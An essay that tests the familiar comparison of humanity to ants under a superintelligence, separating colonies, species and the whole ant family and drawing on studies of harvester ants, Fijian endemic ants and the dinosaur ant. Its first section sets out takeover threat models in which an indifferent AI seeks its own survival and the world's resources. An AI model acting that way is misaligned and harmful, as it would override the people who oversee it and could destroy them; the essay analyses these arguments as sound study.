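# Is humanity like an ant colony, an ant species or all ants?

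## How ants entered the argument about AI, and what the word can stand for

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Some researchers and writers think such a system could end humanity, and they often explain how by comparing people with ants. They say that humans do not hate ants, yet a builder who finds an anthill on the site destroys it and keeps building. Critics answer that humans have built over anthills for thousands of years and ants still live almost everywhere.

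Both remarks are true, but they are about different things. "Ants" can mean the inhabitants of one nest, a species, or a family of about 14,000 species, and human building has affected these very differently. Humanity is a single species that lives on nearly all the habitable land on Earth, and its members trade, travel and talk across all of it. How much we can learn about human survival from either remark depends on whether humanity resembles a nest, a species or the whole family, and in what respect.

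### The anthill and the dam

The best-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from Reddit users in 2015. Max Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reproduced the answers about AI. One question came from someone who taught AI and told students that the press had exaggerated the danger. The teacher argued that software has no motives or malice, that it only optimises a function people wrote, and that the problem to expect is odd behaviour in rare cases. Hawking agreed about malice but did not find this reassuring, because the risk "isn't malice but competence". He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood a valley with an anthill in it. The ants would drown even if the person in charge were not an "evil ant-hater".

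Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, tells nearly the same story. The columnist David Pogue printed excerpts from their conversation in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Tegmark first asked whether Pogue would stamp on an ant on the pavement for fun, and Pogue said no. Tegmark then described a hydroelectric plant with water about to flow and an anthill in the middle of the flood zone. He said the ants were unlucky because the builder's goals "weren't aligned with the goals of the ants" and because the builder was more powerful.

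The two versions are too alike to be a coincidence, and Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board of Tegmark's institute. Both appeared in October 2015. A monthly magazine usually finishes an issue some weeks before publication, so Tegmark had probably told Pogue the story before Hawking's answers appeared. Tegmark or Hawking may have thought of it, or both may have got it from someone else.

Ten years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, made the comparison with a skyscraper instead of a dam. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein about his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said that when people put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the line in *Why Are We Talking About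 Superintelligence?*, where he complains that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone will build a superintelligence. Newport sums up the comparison by saying that once such systems exist "we're all doomed", and "we're the ants". His "we" means all of humanity, whereas the ants in Yudkowsky's example live in one heap.

All these versions are meant to show that indifference is enough to cause harm. A builder who floods an anthill harms the ants without ill will, and one clear case like this proves the point, no matter how often builders flood anthills or how many other anthills there are. The example refutes the common assumption that a dangerous machine would have to be hostile, which lets people dismiss the danger by pointing out that software has no hatred in it.

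The example assumes that the ants are in the way. An indifferent engineer whose reservoir is two valleys away does them no harm. Hawking filled this gap elsewhere in the same session. Following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he argued that a very intelligent AI would probably come to seek survival and more resources whatever its final goal was, since both help with almost any goal, and that this could go badly for the humans who now hold those resources. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, combined indifference with the use of resources in October 2025 on the podcast Clearer Thinking. If AIs do not care about people at all, *and* are using the world's resources for their own ends, then "we tend to die as a side effect". His conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, which concerns the resources of the whole world, while a dam uses only one valley.

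Soares also needs the indifference to be almost complete, since even a faint concern for people might lead a very powerful system to set some land aside for them. He and Yudkowsky accept this, and they argue in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even a small amount, and that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. The case for extinction therefore rests on separate arguments about what AIs will want and how much of the planet they will use. The ants illustrate one step of that case, but listeners who remember only the ants may well mistake them for the whole argument.

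### The reply that the ants are still here

The usual rejoinder is that humans have not killed all the ants and have never tried to. They kill ants that get into the kitchen or live where a building's foundations must go, and otherwise leave them alone. So if a superintelligence related to humans as humans relate to ants, it might kill some people now and then while humanity as a whole went on much as before.

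People who press the point add that humans and ants seldom compete, because they mostly want different things, and that leaving something in place often takes less effort than removing it. A mind far beyond the human one might have needs that overlap even less with ours. Defenders of the warning reply that ants need very little, perhaps a strip of meadow or a garden, and thrive in the air and on the soil that humans look after for themselves. Machines need neither oxygen nor crops, so they would not have that reason to keep the planet fit for people. Defenders also argue that human power is still modest. No one has yet had both the means and a motive to turn every anthill into something else, but a superintelligence with a fast-growing economy might have both.

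These are real disagreements about superintelligence, and knowing more about insects won't settle them. But the two sides also mean different things by "ants". Hawking, Tegmark and Yudkowsky each describe an anthill, while their critics count all the ants in the world. A reservoir that drowns a hundred nests and leaves ants thriving on every hillside around it is consistent with both accounts, so neither side can use it to refute the other.

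A single piece of writing can switch from one count to the other, and the switch is easy to miss. *The dangers of ASI* (artificial superintelligence) says that people do not wage campaigns to wipe out ants, then immediately points out that plenty of children pour boiling water on ant hills. The first remark is about all ants and the second is about single nests. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, the journalist Jonathan Cook (2026) expects a superintelligence to have no more regard for humans than humans have for "less intelligent species, such as ants or spiders", although there are thousands of species of ant and tens of thousands of species of spider.

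### Individuals, colonies, species and the family

The ants people notice are nearly always workers, wingless females who in most species leave breeding to a queen. A colony is a society, usually of one or more queens with their workers and brood (eggs, larvae and pupae), living in one nest or several linked ones. An anthill is the visible part of a nest, so flooding one may kill a whole colony or only part of it. In most species, a mature colony reproduces by sending out winged males and young queens to mate, and each young queen that survives tries to found her own colony. Because workers help the colony reproduce and seldom reproduce themselves, many biologists call a colony a superorganism, a society so integrated that it can be treated as a single organism, with a worker's death resembling the loss of a skin cell.

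Textbooks usually define a species as a set of populations whose members breed with one another and generally not with outsiders. Closely related species are grouped into a genus, and related genera into a family. All living ants belong to one family, Formicidae, and share a common ancestor that lived more than 100 million years ago. The corresponding family for humans is Hominidae, which also includes chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Someone who says "the ants are still here" to show that humanity would still be here is therefore comparing a family with a species.

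Taxonomists have described about 14,000 living ant species and add new ones every year. Estimates of the true total run to 20,000 or more. The best estimate of the number of individual ants is roughly 20 quadrillion (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>), from *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), in which Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues pooled 489 field studies.

Nobody has counted the world's ant colonies. The phrase "billions of colonies" comes from dividing the number of ants, about 20 quadrillion, by a guess at the average colony size, and it is best read as a cautious lower bound. Colonies range from a few dozen ants, or fewer, to around 20 million. An average of a million, which is surely far too high, would give 20 billion colonies, and an average of ten thousand would give two trillion. For the total to fall below one billion, the average colony would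 have to hold more than 20 million ants, about as many as the largest driver ant colonies in Africa. A few invasive species form networks of nests whose members treat one another as nestmates over hundreds of kilometres, and it is debatable whether to count such a network as one colony or as thousands.

A dam's effect on any of these units depends on two areas, the range and the footprint. The range of a species is the whole area where it lives. The footprint of a project is the area it makes unliveable for the unit in question, which can extend well beyond the construction site, for instance when a dam dries out the ground downstream. Footprints also differ between creatures, since a reservoir is unliveable for ants but good for carp. When the footprint covers only part of the range, the result is local loss, meaning that the species disappears from one place but survives in others. Extinction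 is the death of its last member anywhere.

Local loss is often reversible. If the engineers later drain the reservoir, young queens can fly in from the surrounding hills and found new colonies on the old lake bed. Biologists call this recolonisation. It requires survivors elsewhere, so it can't happen after extinction. The risk of extinction depends heavily on the size of a species' range. Some ants are endemic to one island or mountain, meaning they live nowhere else. A narrow-range species is one whose range is small enough for a single local change to reach all of it, so bulldozing that would cause only a local loss of a widespread species can make a narrow-range species extinct.

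Four units on the ant side could plausibly stand for humanity.

| Unit | How many there are | What counts as its end | Whether anything can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colony | Billions at least | The queen or queens die without successors and the last workers die off | Yes. A young queen from another colony can found a new one on the same ground |
| One narrow-range species | Many of the 14,000 or so; no settled count | The last member dies, and one local change can be enough | No. Another species may take over its ground and food |
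| One widespread species | Many of the 14,000 or so; no settled count | The last member dies in every part of the range | A lost population, yes, by recolonisation. The species, no |
| The whole family | One | The last ant of the last species dies | No. Other insects might do some of the same work in the soil |

A colony differs most from an ant species, the ant family and humanity in how easily it can be replaced. From its own members' point of view, a flooded colony is gone for good, but the species is always producing more colonies. New ant species evolve too slowly to replace lost ones on a timescale that would matter to anyone, and nothing would produce another humanity. The ant family persists partly because it contains thousands of species and can lose many of them and still exist.

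### When a comparison supports a conclusion

Humans and ants differ in many ways, but both build, farm and wage war, so it is easy to dismiss a comparison between them and nearly as easy to make one sound apt. Judging the comparison requires some way to tell which features matter, and three writers on analogy have worked out most of how to do that.

In structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983, an analogy pairs the objects in a familiar domain with those in a less familiar one. It carries over the relations among the objects but drops most of their individual properties. In the old comparison of the atom to the solar system, the sun pairs with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The analogy carries over the relations that the central body is heavier than the others, that it attracts them, and that they go round it, but drops the sun's heat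 and colour. Gentner added that people prefer to carry over relations that are connected to one another, especially by cause and effect, and leave out isolated ones.

Gentner was mainly describing how people reason by analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse had earlier asked, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), when such reasoning is justified. Hesse pictured an analogy as two columns, each listing the features of one domain. Similarities link features across the columns, and connections, usually causal, link features within each column. A similarity is of little use for predicting a feature unless the similar features are connected to it within their columns. Hesse also separated the known similarities from the known differences, and both from the features not yet known to be either. She called this last group the neutral analogy, and any prediction has to come from it.

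In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha turned this into something close to a procedure. The arguer must first explain how the features of the familiar case lead to the result, then look for any reason why the same connection could not hold in the new case. The argument fails if the cases differ in something the connection depends on, but other differences don't matter. An argument that passes this test makes its conclusion plausible but falls well short of proving it.

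Together, these give a simple test. A comparison supports a conclusion only if the shared features are the ones that produce it, so the same comparison can support one conclusion and not another.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve ant interests, and asks what success could have looked like, given that ants cannot conceive of a vaccine or a planet. In one imagined future, humans fill other worlds with laboratories to protect what Conitzer calls "a single species on a single planet". Ants are in fact many species, but the mistake does not affect the conclusion, which is about how little a weaker mind can specify in advance. Conitzer also concedes that humans and ants both evolved whereas people make AI, and replies, correctly, that this does not matter for the argument. It would matter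 a great deal to someone arguing that an AI is bound to be indifferent to us, since ants had no part in shaping human motives. Katja Grace (2023) asks the same kind of question about the saying that humans do not trade with ants, and finds that the main reason, that the two cannot communicate, would not carry over to AI.

Hawking's example passes the test for the conclusion he drew. The colony dies because the builder is far stronger, wants something that requires the valley, and doesn't care enough about the ants to change the plan, while the ants can neither stop the work nor escape in time. Their six legs and small brains matter only because they make the ants weak. If the same conditions ever held between a superintelligence and some group of people, the outcome for that group should be similar.

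No species dies out in Hawking's valley or under Yudkowsky's skyscraper, so neither story contains a cause of extinction that could also apply to humanity. Anyone who wants to argue from animals to human extinction has to find species that someone else's project wiped out, then work out why they died out when others survived. The rejoinder that ants as a family have survived human building likewise has to explain why they did. The reasons may be their modest needs, their enormous numbers, their spread over every continent except Antarctica, or their division into thousands of species that live in different ways. Humanity is also widespread, but it is a single species with large needs.

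## One colony: an anthill in the way of a dam

Ant colonies die all the time, even where nobody builds a dam. Knowing how colonies begin, how long they last and what usually ends them helps us judge what Hawking's dam adds to the risks they already face, and whether humanity is much like the colony it drowns.

### How a colony lives and dies

The red harvester ant gathers seeds in the deserts of the American south-west. In the 1980s the biologist Deborah Gordon began a yearly census of its colonies on ten hectares near Rodeo, New Mexico, where about 300 of them live at any one time. *Rainfall, neighbors, and foraging* (Sundaram, Steiner and Gordon, 2022) describes the life of a colony there. Once a year, winged males and young queens from many colonies gather to mate. The males then die, and each mated queen flies off alone, digs a nest and lays the eggs that will become her first workers.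 The workers are all her sterile daughters and live for only about a year, so she has to keep replacing them. After about five years the colony starts to send out males and young queens of its own. It lasts 20 to 30 years, until the queen dies. The workers do not adopt another queen, so the colony ends when the last worker dies.

Very few young queens get that far. Ingram, Pilko and colleagues (2013), in *Colony life history and lifetime reproductive success of red harvester ant colonies*, report that about 99% of those at the mating gathering never start a colony. Workers from established colonies often attack queens looking for somewhere to dig. Queens still dig many hundreds of new nests on the site each year, but only 10 to 50 of these are alive a year later. Ingram and colleagues used genetic markers to trace parentage between colonies, and found that only 49 of the 199 colonies old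 enough to have daughters had any on the site, though others may have had some beyond its edges. *Leaf endophyte load influences fungal garden development in leaf-cutting ants* reports that in one South American leafcutter species, fewer than 2% of new nests last until the first workers emerge.

How long a successful colony lives depends on the species. *Life history, nest longevity, sex ratio, and nest architecture* gives an average lifespan of about two years for the established nests of one small fungus-growing ant. At the other extreme, Jaimes-Nino and Oettler (2025), in *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, list harvester ant queens that reached 37 and 42 years, though they distrust many other records. According to her keeper's note, one captive black garden ant queen was caught in August 1931 and lived until April 1950, which is less than 19 years, but biologists often repeat that she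 lived for almost 29. In some species daughters take over from the old queen, and Jaimes-Nino and Oettler call such colonies theoretically immortal, though nobody has yet checked whether they age.

### Flooding, digging and paving

Ants are hard to drown. In the early summer of 2013, the river Saale flooded a field in Jena, Germany, where ecologists were growing 80 plots of grassland plants. The plots were underwater for between 4 and 24 days. Hertzog, Ebeling and colleagues expected few colonies to survive, but about a month after the water had gone, ants came to their tuna and honey baits in 68 of the 80 plots, the same number as in a survey seven years earlier (*High Survival of Lasius niger during Summer Flooding in a European Grassland*, 2016). Nearly all were black garden ants. They were unlikely to be newcomers, because the species had not yet had its mating flights that year and there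 were too many workers for young colonies.

Hertzog and colleagues think the ants survived the flood in air trapped inside their nests. They cite laboratory tests in which about half the workers of this species were still alive after nine weeks underwater with air bubbles. The field seldom floods because a hydroelectric dam regulates the river. But trapped air could not keep a colony alive under a dam's reservoir, which stays full for decades.

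Some species leave instead. Red imported fire ants link their bodies into a raft and float off with their queen, and *Raft Formation by the Red Imported Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta* reports that the brood and trapped bubbles help the raft last. Other colonies walk. Mann's *Literature for 1911 on the Behavior of Ants and Myrmecophiles* summarises a colleague's account of harvesting ants that abandoned a bad nest and marched to another in double columns with their young and stored grain. A large reservoir can take months to fill, so colonies near the future shore might escape this way, though a colony several kilometres from dry land almost certainly would not.

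Digging is quicker, and what happens afterwards depends largely on whether the queen survives. A young queen stripped of her workers can raise a new brood if she has enough body fat. A harvester ant colony that loses its queen will die out, even if thousands of workers survive for months. Paving the ground around a nest could starve the colony without touching the nest itself. Harvester ants search for seeds up to 20 metres from home, and Sundaram and colleagues found that a colony's chance of surviving the year depends on how much foraging ground it has. Other ants benefit from construction. *The Reproductive Biology of Fire Ant Societies* describes the red imported fire ant as a "weedy" species that depends on finding disturbed ground, and building sites have plenty of it.

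### Ten million colonies out of a trillion

Suppose a reservoir covers 100 km² of land with one ant nest on every 10 m². The water destroys 10 million colonies, assuming none escape. Now suppose they all belong to a species that ranges over 10 million km², roughly the area of Canada. If the nests are equally dense everywhere, the species has a trillion colonies and loses 0.001% of them.

One nest per 10 m² is a high density. The harvester ants in New Mexico have about one per 330 m², and at that density the reservoir would drown 300,000 colonies instead of 10 million. The percentage lost would stay the same, because a lower density reduces the total and the loss by the same factor. It would change only if the species were much more common in the valley than elsewhere.

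Far more colonies die in a normal year than the dam drowns. At the New Mexico site, 10 to 50 young colonies join the 300 or so already there each year. If the population is steady, about as many must die, which is very roughly a tenth of the total. If the imaginary species had the same turnover, 100 billion of its colonies would die each year, ten thousand times as many as the dam kills. New colonies normally take over the ground of dead ones, but they can't settle on ground the dam has flooded.

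They can soon resettle any land that the builders cleared along the shore, since Ingram and colleagues found daughter colonies an average of 154 metres from their parents. If the engineers drained the reservoir, the ants would take much longer to reach its middle. In a lake 10 km square, the centre is 5 km from the shore, or more than 30 steps of 154 metres, and a new colony needs about five years before it sends out queens. At that rate, harvester ants would take some 160 years to get there. They would probably be faster, because the speed of the spread depends on the few queens that fly farthest, and a study plot about 400 metres long was too small to record them.

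### Human society as a superorganism

The reservoir hardly affects the species because nearly all its colonies are elsewhere. The simplest reason to match humanity with a single colony is that no other humanity exists to resettle the Earth if this one died out. People also share one home, the Earth, as the ants of a colony share a nest, and they divide their work so finely that hardly anyone could live as they do now without the labour of strangers.

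Some scientists go further and argue that human society is, or is becoming, a superorganism. The classic statement of the idea is *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), by the entomologist William Morton Wheeler. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, reproduces, and protects itself and its offspring, and he argued that an ant colony literally is one. The queen and the winged males and females correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and the workers to the rest of its body. A colony also keeps itself separate from other colonies, grows to a size typical of its species and replaces lost members. Wheeler counted human society as a real organism too.

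Later biologists have mostly been stricter. Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, who brought the word back into wide use with their book *The Superorganism* (2009), reserve its narrowest sense for advanced insect colonies whose members hardly compete over who breeds. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes the biologist Jacobus Boomsma's proposed test, under which a colony becomes a superorganism when its workers' bodies irreversibly commit them to helping instead of breeding. Humans plainly fail this test. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* accepts that humans do not form superorganisms the way insects do, but argues that farming bound most of humanity into an "economic superorganism", a single productive whole.

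Carmel (2023) makes the most detailed recent case for the resemblance in *Human societal development*, comparing the growth of human societies over 12,000 years with the way single cells became bodies and solitary insects became colonies. The largest society has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherers had perhaps two to four roles, while a current American list of occupations has 5,412. Carmel also argues that since the first cities of Mesopotamia, nearly 6,000 years ago, people have been almost unable to break away and survive entirely on their own. But Carmel concedes that even a society of billions has not split into breeders and non-breeders, which were the first roles to separate when insects began to form colonies.

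In *The superorganism account of human sociality*, the psychologist Selin Kesebir (2012) asked instead how far human psychology has the features of a superorganism, such as ways of joining individuals into a unit and getting them to act as one. Kesebir concluded that people can display these features partly and flexibly, mainly when they identify with a group and especially when something threatens it. A soldier may behave rather like an ant in wartime and stop once the war is over. Ainsworth, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) give a reason to doubt that people work best as parts of a hive. Their review of research found that groups did better when members remained distinct and accountable individuals. Members who blended into the group tended to slack off and failed to pool what they knew. This is evidence against treating people as interchangeable cells, but not against the division of labour,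 which needs people to differ.

The item on Kesebir's list that matters most for survival is a common fate. A harvester ant colony has one because all its members depend on the same queen and live in the same place. People in a nation at war may feel that they share a fate, and the feeling may make them cooperate, but they still don't all live in the same place. So even if human society were a superorganism, it would not follow that a dam, or any other single disaster, could end it.

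### Survivors who can start again

Without a queen, harvester ant workers can't produce more workers, even if there are ten thousand of them. Most people, by contrast, can have children at some point in their lives, and no single death prevents the others from doing so. If a catastrophe left several thousand people alive in one region, they could in principle grow into a large population again.

Carmel's evidence that people can no longer break away from society does little to weaken this point, because a small band of survivors would lack nearly all of those 5,412 occupations but would not need most of them. Carmel notes that people can change their occupations. An accountant can learn to grow potatoes, whereas a harvester ant worker cannot become a queen. Carmel also mentions the small group of Polynesians who settled Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, in the twelfth or thirteenth century and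 founded an independent society. The survivors of a modern catastrophe would be much poorer, and if it had ruined the soil or the climate, they might not survive for long.

Colonies of some other ants can survive losing a queen. Wheeler described colonies with forty or fifty fertile queens, so the death of one would matter little. In *Harpegnathos saltator*, an Asian species, workers can mate, and after the queen dies they hold ritual contests to decide which of them will lay eggs. Colonies like these are a better match for humanity, but they would still drown if their nest were in the middle of the reservoir. They could rebuild only if some ants survived, which depends mostly on where the nest is.

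Humanity differs from a colony most in how widely it is spread. A colony usually lives within a few dozen metres of its nest, so a project that reaches the nest usually covers the whole colony. People live on every continent, and no dam or city ever built comes close to covering them all. A village, like Hawking's anthill, can lie wholly inside a project's footprint, and a builder could destroy it without malice. The same could happen to humanity if a superintelligence took over the world's land and resources on the scale Soares describes, but the anthill comparison is not evidence of how likely a project of that size is.

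## One species in few places: the ants of Fiji and the dinosaur ant

A narrow-range species may have no colonies outside a single valley, so losing that valley matters far more to it than it did to the species with a trillion colonies. If people have ever wiped out an ant species without meaning to, it probably had a narrow range. Such species are therefore a better test than garden ants of how safe it is to be in the way.

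### Ants in Fiji since people arrived

Fiji has more than 300 islands, and people first settled them about 3,000 years ago. Nobody counted the ants then, or for most of the time since, so Liu, Sarnat and colleagues used DNA from museum specimens to work out how ant populations had changed. They published the results as *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025). According to the environmental news site Mongabay, they sequenced more than 4,100 specimens from 144 species, or about 28 per species. Of those species, 88 are endemic to Fiji and 16 arrived after European colonisation. Most of the other 40 are presumably native to several Pacific islands.

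DNA breaks up in a dead insect, so the team used methods designed for short fragments, according to *Island ant communities show signs of ‘insect apocalypse’* from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where some of the team worked. They compared the fragments across species to see which ants were related, and concluded that ants had colonised Fiji at least 65 times. Some came millions of years ago and evolved into species found nowhere else, and the most recent came with global trade.

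Liu and colleagues then estimated whether each species' population had been growing or shrinking. They found that 79% of the endemic species, about 70 of the 88, are in decline. The declines began after people arrived and sped up in the past 300 years, when Europeans brought new crops, farming methods and species. Ants that reached Fiji recently are becoming more numerous.

### What the DNA measures

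Geneticists who reconstruct a population's history this way estimate its effective population size, usually written N<sub>e</sub>. An idealised population that mates at random and stays the same size would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one if it had N<sub>e</sub> breeders.

The estimate depends on how long ago two copies of a gene shared an ancestor. A population of N breeders with two copies each has 2N copies, so two copies picked at random have a 1 in 2N chance of descending from the same copy one generation earlier. Their common ancestor is therefore 2N generations back on average. Mutations build up along both lines of descent, so if each letter of DNA has a chance μ of mutating per generation, the fraction of letters that differ between the two copies is about 4Nμ. With 100,000 breeders and a mutation rate of one in 300 million, that is one letter in 750. The figure for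 ants is somewhat lower, because male ants carry only one copy of each gene.

One such comparison gives only a rough average over a very long time. To detect changes, researchers compare many stretches of DNA, whose common ancestors lived at different dates. If a population shrank 300 years ago, unusually many pairs will share an ancestor from the past 300 years, because there were fewer parents to descend from. A shrinking population also loses its rare variants first, and a growing one has plenty of new ones. Researchers look for the history that best explains the whole pattern. The dates are in generations, and researchers have to assume how fast ants mutate and breed to convert them to years, so "3,000 years" is approximate.

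Effective size is very different from a head count. Workers in most species don't breed, so a nest of 10,000 workers whose queen mated once adds about as much to the effective size as a single breeding pair. Generations with few breeders also affect it more than those with many, because the effective size over several generations is close to the harmonic mean of the sizes in each. If a population has 1,000 breeders for nine generations and 10 for one, the ordinary average is 901, but the effective size is about 92. The number of ants can therefore recover long before the effective size does. Clearing can also cut a forest into patches where the ants breed only with their neighbours, and a method that assumes one well-mixed population may then show a steeper decline than really happened.

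A species can survive a steep fall in its effective size. *Hylaeus navai*, a bee that lives in the treetops in Fiji, still exists, although *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees* estimates that its effective size has fallen by about 99% since European colonisation, with a range from 81.6% to 99.9%. A loss that large makes extinction more likely, because a small population can die out in one bad season and has little genetic variation to help it adapt.

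The Fiji study could not have found extinctions, because its specimens were collected in the past few decades and would not include an ant that died out a thousand years ago. If early farmers did wipe out some ants, the 79% figure excludes them and understates the harm.

### Which species declined, and why

Among the endemic ants, sensitivity to habitat disturbance was the best predictor of decline. Beckwith reports in *Revealed*, a summary for the publisher of the journal *Science*, that most of Fiji's endemic ants live in intact forest high in the mountains, while the expanding species do well in the disturbed lowlands. The few endemic species that are not declining tend to be the ones that cope best with towns and farmland, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*.

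The researchers could not determine the exact cause of the decline. Evan Economo, one of the senior authors, thinks the introduced ants probably contributed, along with other pressures. In 1961 E. O. Wilson, who had studied the ants of Fiji and its neighbours, proposed an explanation that doesn't require people, in which island species go through a cycle. Newcomers spread along coasts and open ground, their descendants adapt to the forest interior, and these specialists then dwindle and die out. Other genetic work on Fijian ants partly supports this. But species that arrived at very different times should be at different stages of the cycle, so it doesn't easily explain why so many began to decline within the same 3,000 years. The timing suggests that people were responsible, even if some of these species were already in slow decline.

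The first settlers and the later planters cleared forest to grow food, not to get rid of ants, and ships brought other ants by accident. Their indifference resembles that in Hawking's story, except that the losses have built up over about a hundred generations of people and affect whole species.

The ant family can flourish in a place while most of the species found only there decline. Someone who looked in a Fijian town or cane field would find plenty of ants and might conclude that ants do well alongside people. That person would probably notice nothing if all 88 endemic species disappeared. But introduced ants would not replace everything that was lost. One endemic species, *Philidris nagasau*, plants and fertilises its own crops under the bark of trees and feeds on their flowers. Mongabay describes it as the only animal besides humans known to practise true plant agriculture.

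### The ant in the path of a telephone line

The dinosaur ant, *Nothomyrmecia macrops*, is a yellowish ant about a centimetre long that hunts alone on cold nights. Its nickname comes from the many features it shares with very early ants. Amateur naturalists collected the first specimens in Western Australia in 1931 but did not note exactly where. Entomologists searched for it for decades, and some feared that it had died out. In October 1977 the entomologist Robert Taylor was leading a party west to look for it when they stopped for the night near Poochera, a small town in South Australia. Taylor went out with a torch and found one, about 1,000 km short of where they had meant to search.

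AntWiki's page on the dinosaur ant, *Nothomyrmecia macrops*, reproduces Taylor's first report, from 1978. The ants seemed to occupy only a few hectares and to be absent from similar ground next to that area. If the whole species had lived there, one crew could have destroyed it in a day.

According to Rewilding the World's *Australian Ant*, a crew installing underground telephone wires bulldozed and burnt the place where the ants had been found. The species also lived elsewhere, which is how popular accounts usually explain its survival, but it had not disappeared from Poochera either. In *Notes on the Distribution of the Dinosaur Ant Nothomyrmecia macrops Clark* (1998), Watts, McArthur and Foster describe testing the methods for their 1995 survey on the ants at Poochera. They do not mention the telephone line. The crew most likely destroyed one patch of nests, and others nearby survived.

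In the late afternoon, the survey team smeared honey on 50 to 80 tree trunks at each site, and after dark they came back to see what was feeding. They tried 74 sites, generally for one night each, and found the ant at 17 of them. With Poochera, that makes 18 known sites across about 400 km. The Australian government's scientific committee on threatened species has also used the figure of 18. There are probably more, since the ant often stays in its nest on warm nights and the team could easily have missed it.

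Watts and colleagues called the ant "relatively common" in old mallee, a dry woodland of many-stemmed eucalypts, and did not think it endangered as long as nobody cleared much more of that woodland. The Red List, the best-known international list of threatened species, has nevertheless classed it as Critically Endangered since 1996, two years before they published. Australian Geographic's *Dinosaur ant* gives that category and notes that the species is not on the national list under Australian law. People found the ant along 400 km of South Australia between 1977 and 1995 because they had started looking there on cold nights with honey, not because it had spread.

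When the bulldozers came, the species was much safer than anyone knew, because it had colonies that nobody had found. But those distant colonies could not easily have replaced the ones at Poochera. Dinosaur ant queens have stubby wings and cannot fly, so a new queen has to walk. Taylor suggested that short wings might suit an ant that lives in small pockets of good habitat, where a queen that flew off would probably land somewhere unsuitable, but he worried that the species might be "dangerously overspecialized" in this respect. If the crew had cleared every nest around Poochera and the nearest remaining colonies had been 50 km away, the species would have survived, but Poochera might have had no dinosaur ants for thousands of years.

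The other sites are less safe than you might expect from their number, because much of the remaining habitat is in strips along roads, where people lay cables, and only two of the sites Watts and colleagues found are in reserves. A single cable could not reach all 18 sites, which are spread over 400 km, but many small projects together might, each planned by people who assumed that more of these ants lived elsewhere.

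### Seven summits on Majorca

Under the rules of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List, the number of locations a species has depends partly on what threatens it. AntWiki's *Conservation status* reprints the rules, which define a "location" as an area in which a single threatening event can rapidly affect every member of the species that lives there. The dinosaur ant has at least 18 locations if the threat is a telephone line, but it may have only one if the threat is a warming climate, because it forages on cold nights and all its sites could lose them together.

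*Lasius balearicus*, a small yellowish-brown ant from the Spanish island of Majorca, shows the difference more clearly. Talavera, Espadaler and Vila first described it as a species in *Discovered just before extinction?*. Between 2008 and 2012 they searched eight of the island's major peaks from bottom to top, spending a whole day on each. They found one to six nests on each of seven peaks, always on open rocky ground with low shrubs, between 800 and 1,400 metres up. The eighth peak was high enough but covered in trees.

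Researchers found the ant occupying 8 km² and, judging by climate and vegetation, thought it might occupy as much as 105 km². They assumed it has fewer than 2,500 nests in all. Its DNA suggests it split from its nearest relatives about 1.5 million years ago.

In the summer of 2013 a fire burned 23 km² on Puig Galatzó, the mountain with the southernmost known nests. That is nearly three times the area where anyone had seen the species, but the fire did not reach the ants on the other six mountains. Unlike dinosaur ant queens, the queens of this species can fly. Talavera and colleagues found almost no genetic difference between the peaks, which suggests that ants have moved between them fairly recently. If the fire did kill the nests on Puig Galatzó, new queens from the other mountains could probably resettle it once the shrubs grew back.

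Warming would reach all seven summits, and the ants could not move uphill to stay cool, as species often can, because they already live on the highest ground on the island. The nearest other mountains that might suit them are across the sea. Talavera and colleagues combined eight kinds of statistical model with three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. In the two scenarios with higher emissions, the models projected no suitable ground by 2080. In the scenario with the lowest emissions, the ant had a very low chance of surviving on about one square kilometre at each of the two main peaks.

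These forecasts are uncertain because they rest on only ten map squares where the ant was present, and the species has already survived much larger climate swings than those forecast. Talavera and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that goats, fires and the upward spread of forest could make the present warming harder to survive than earlier changes. They recommended that the IUCN list the ant as Endangered. Even if the 2080 date is wrong, the ant has no higher ground to move to.

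A fire on one mountain is an independent risk, one that strikes each place separately. Warming is a common cause, which strikes many or all places at once. Suppose each of a species' sites has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a century, independently of the others. The species' chance of extinction is then 10% with one site, 1% with two, and one in ten million with seven. But if a single event with a 10% chance would destroy every site, the species has a 10% chance of extinction no matter how many sites it has.

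So a species can outlive a project that destroys one of its sites if it also lives at a second site that the project doesn't reach. Humanity lives in a vast number of places if the threat is a dam, but they all count as one if the threat would make the whole planet's air or climate unliveable. An argument that people are safer because they live in many places therefore needs to specify the kind of threat.

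### How little the record of extinctions can tell

Nobody knows how many ant species people have already wiped out. The IUCN has a specialist group to assess the world's ants, but AntWiki counts only 141 ant species on the Red List, about 1% of the 14,578 living species and subspecies. Most of the 141 are in one of the three threatened categories (Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered), but this doesn't mean that most ants are threatened, because specialists tended to put forward species they were already worried about, such as rare ants that live as parasites in the nests of other ants. The other 99% are absent because nobody has assessed them, so their absence doesn't show that they are safe.

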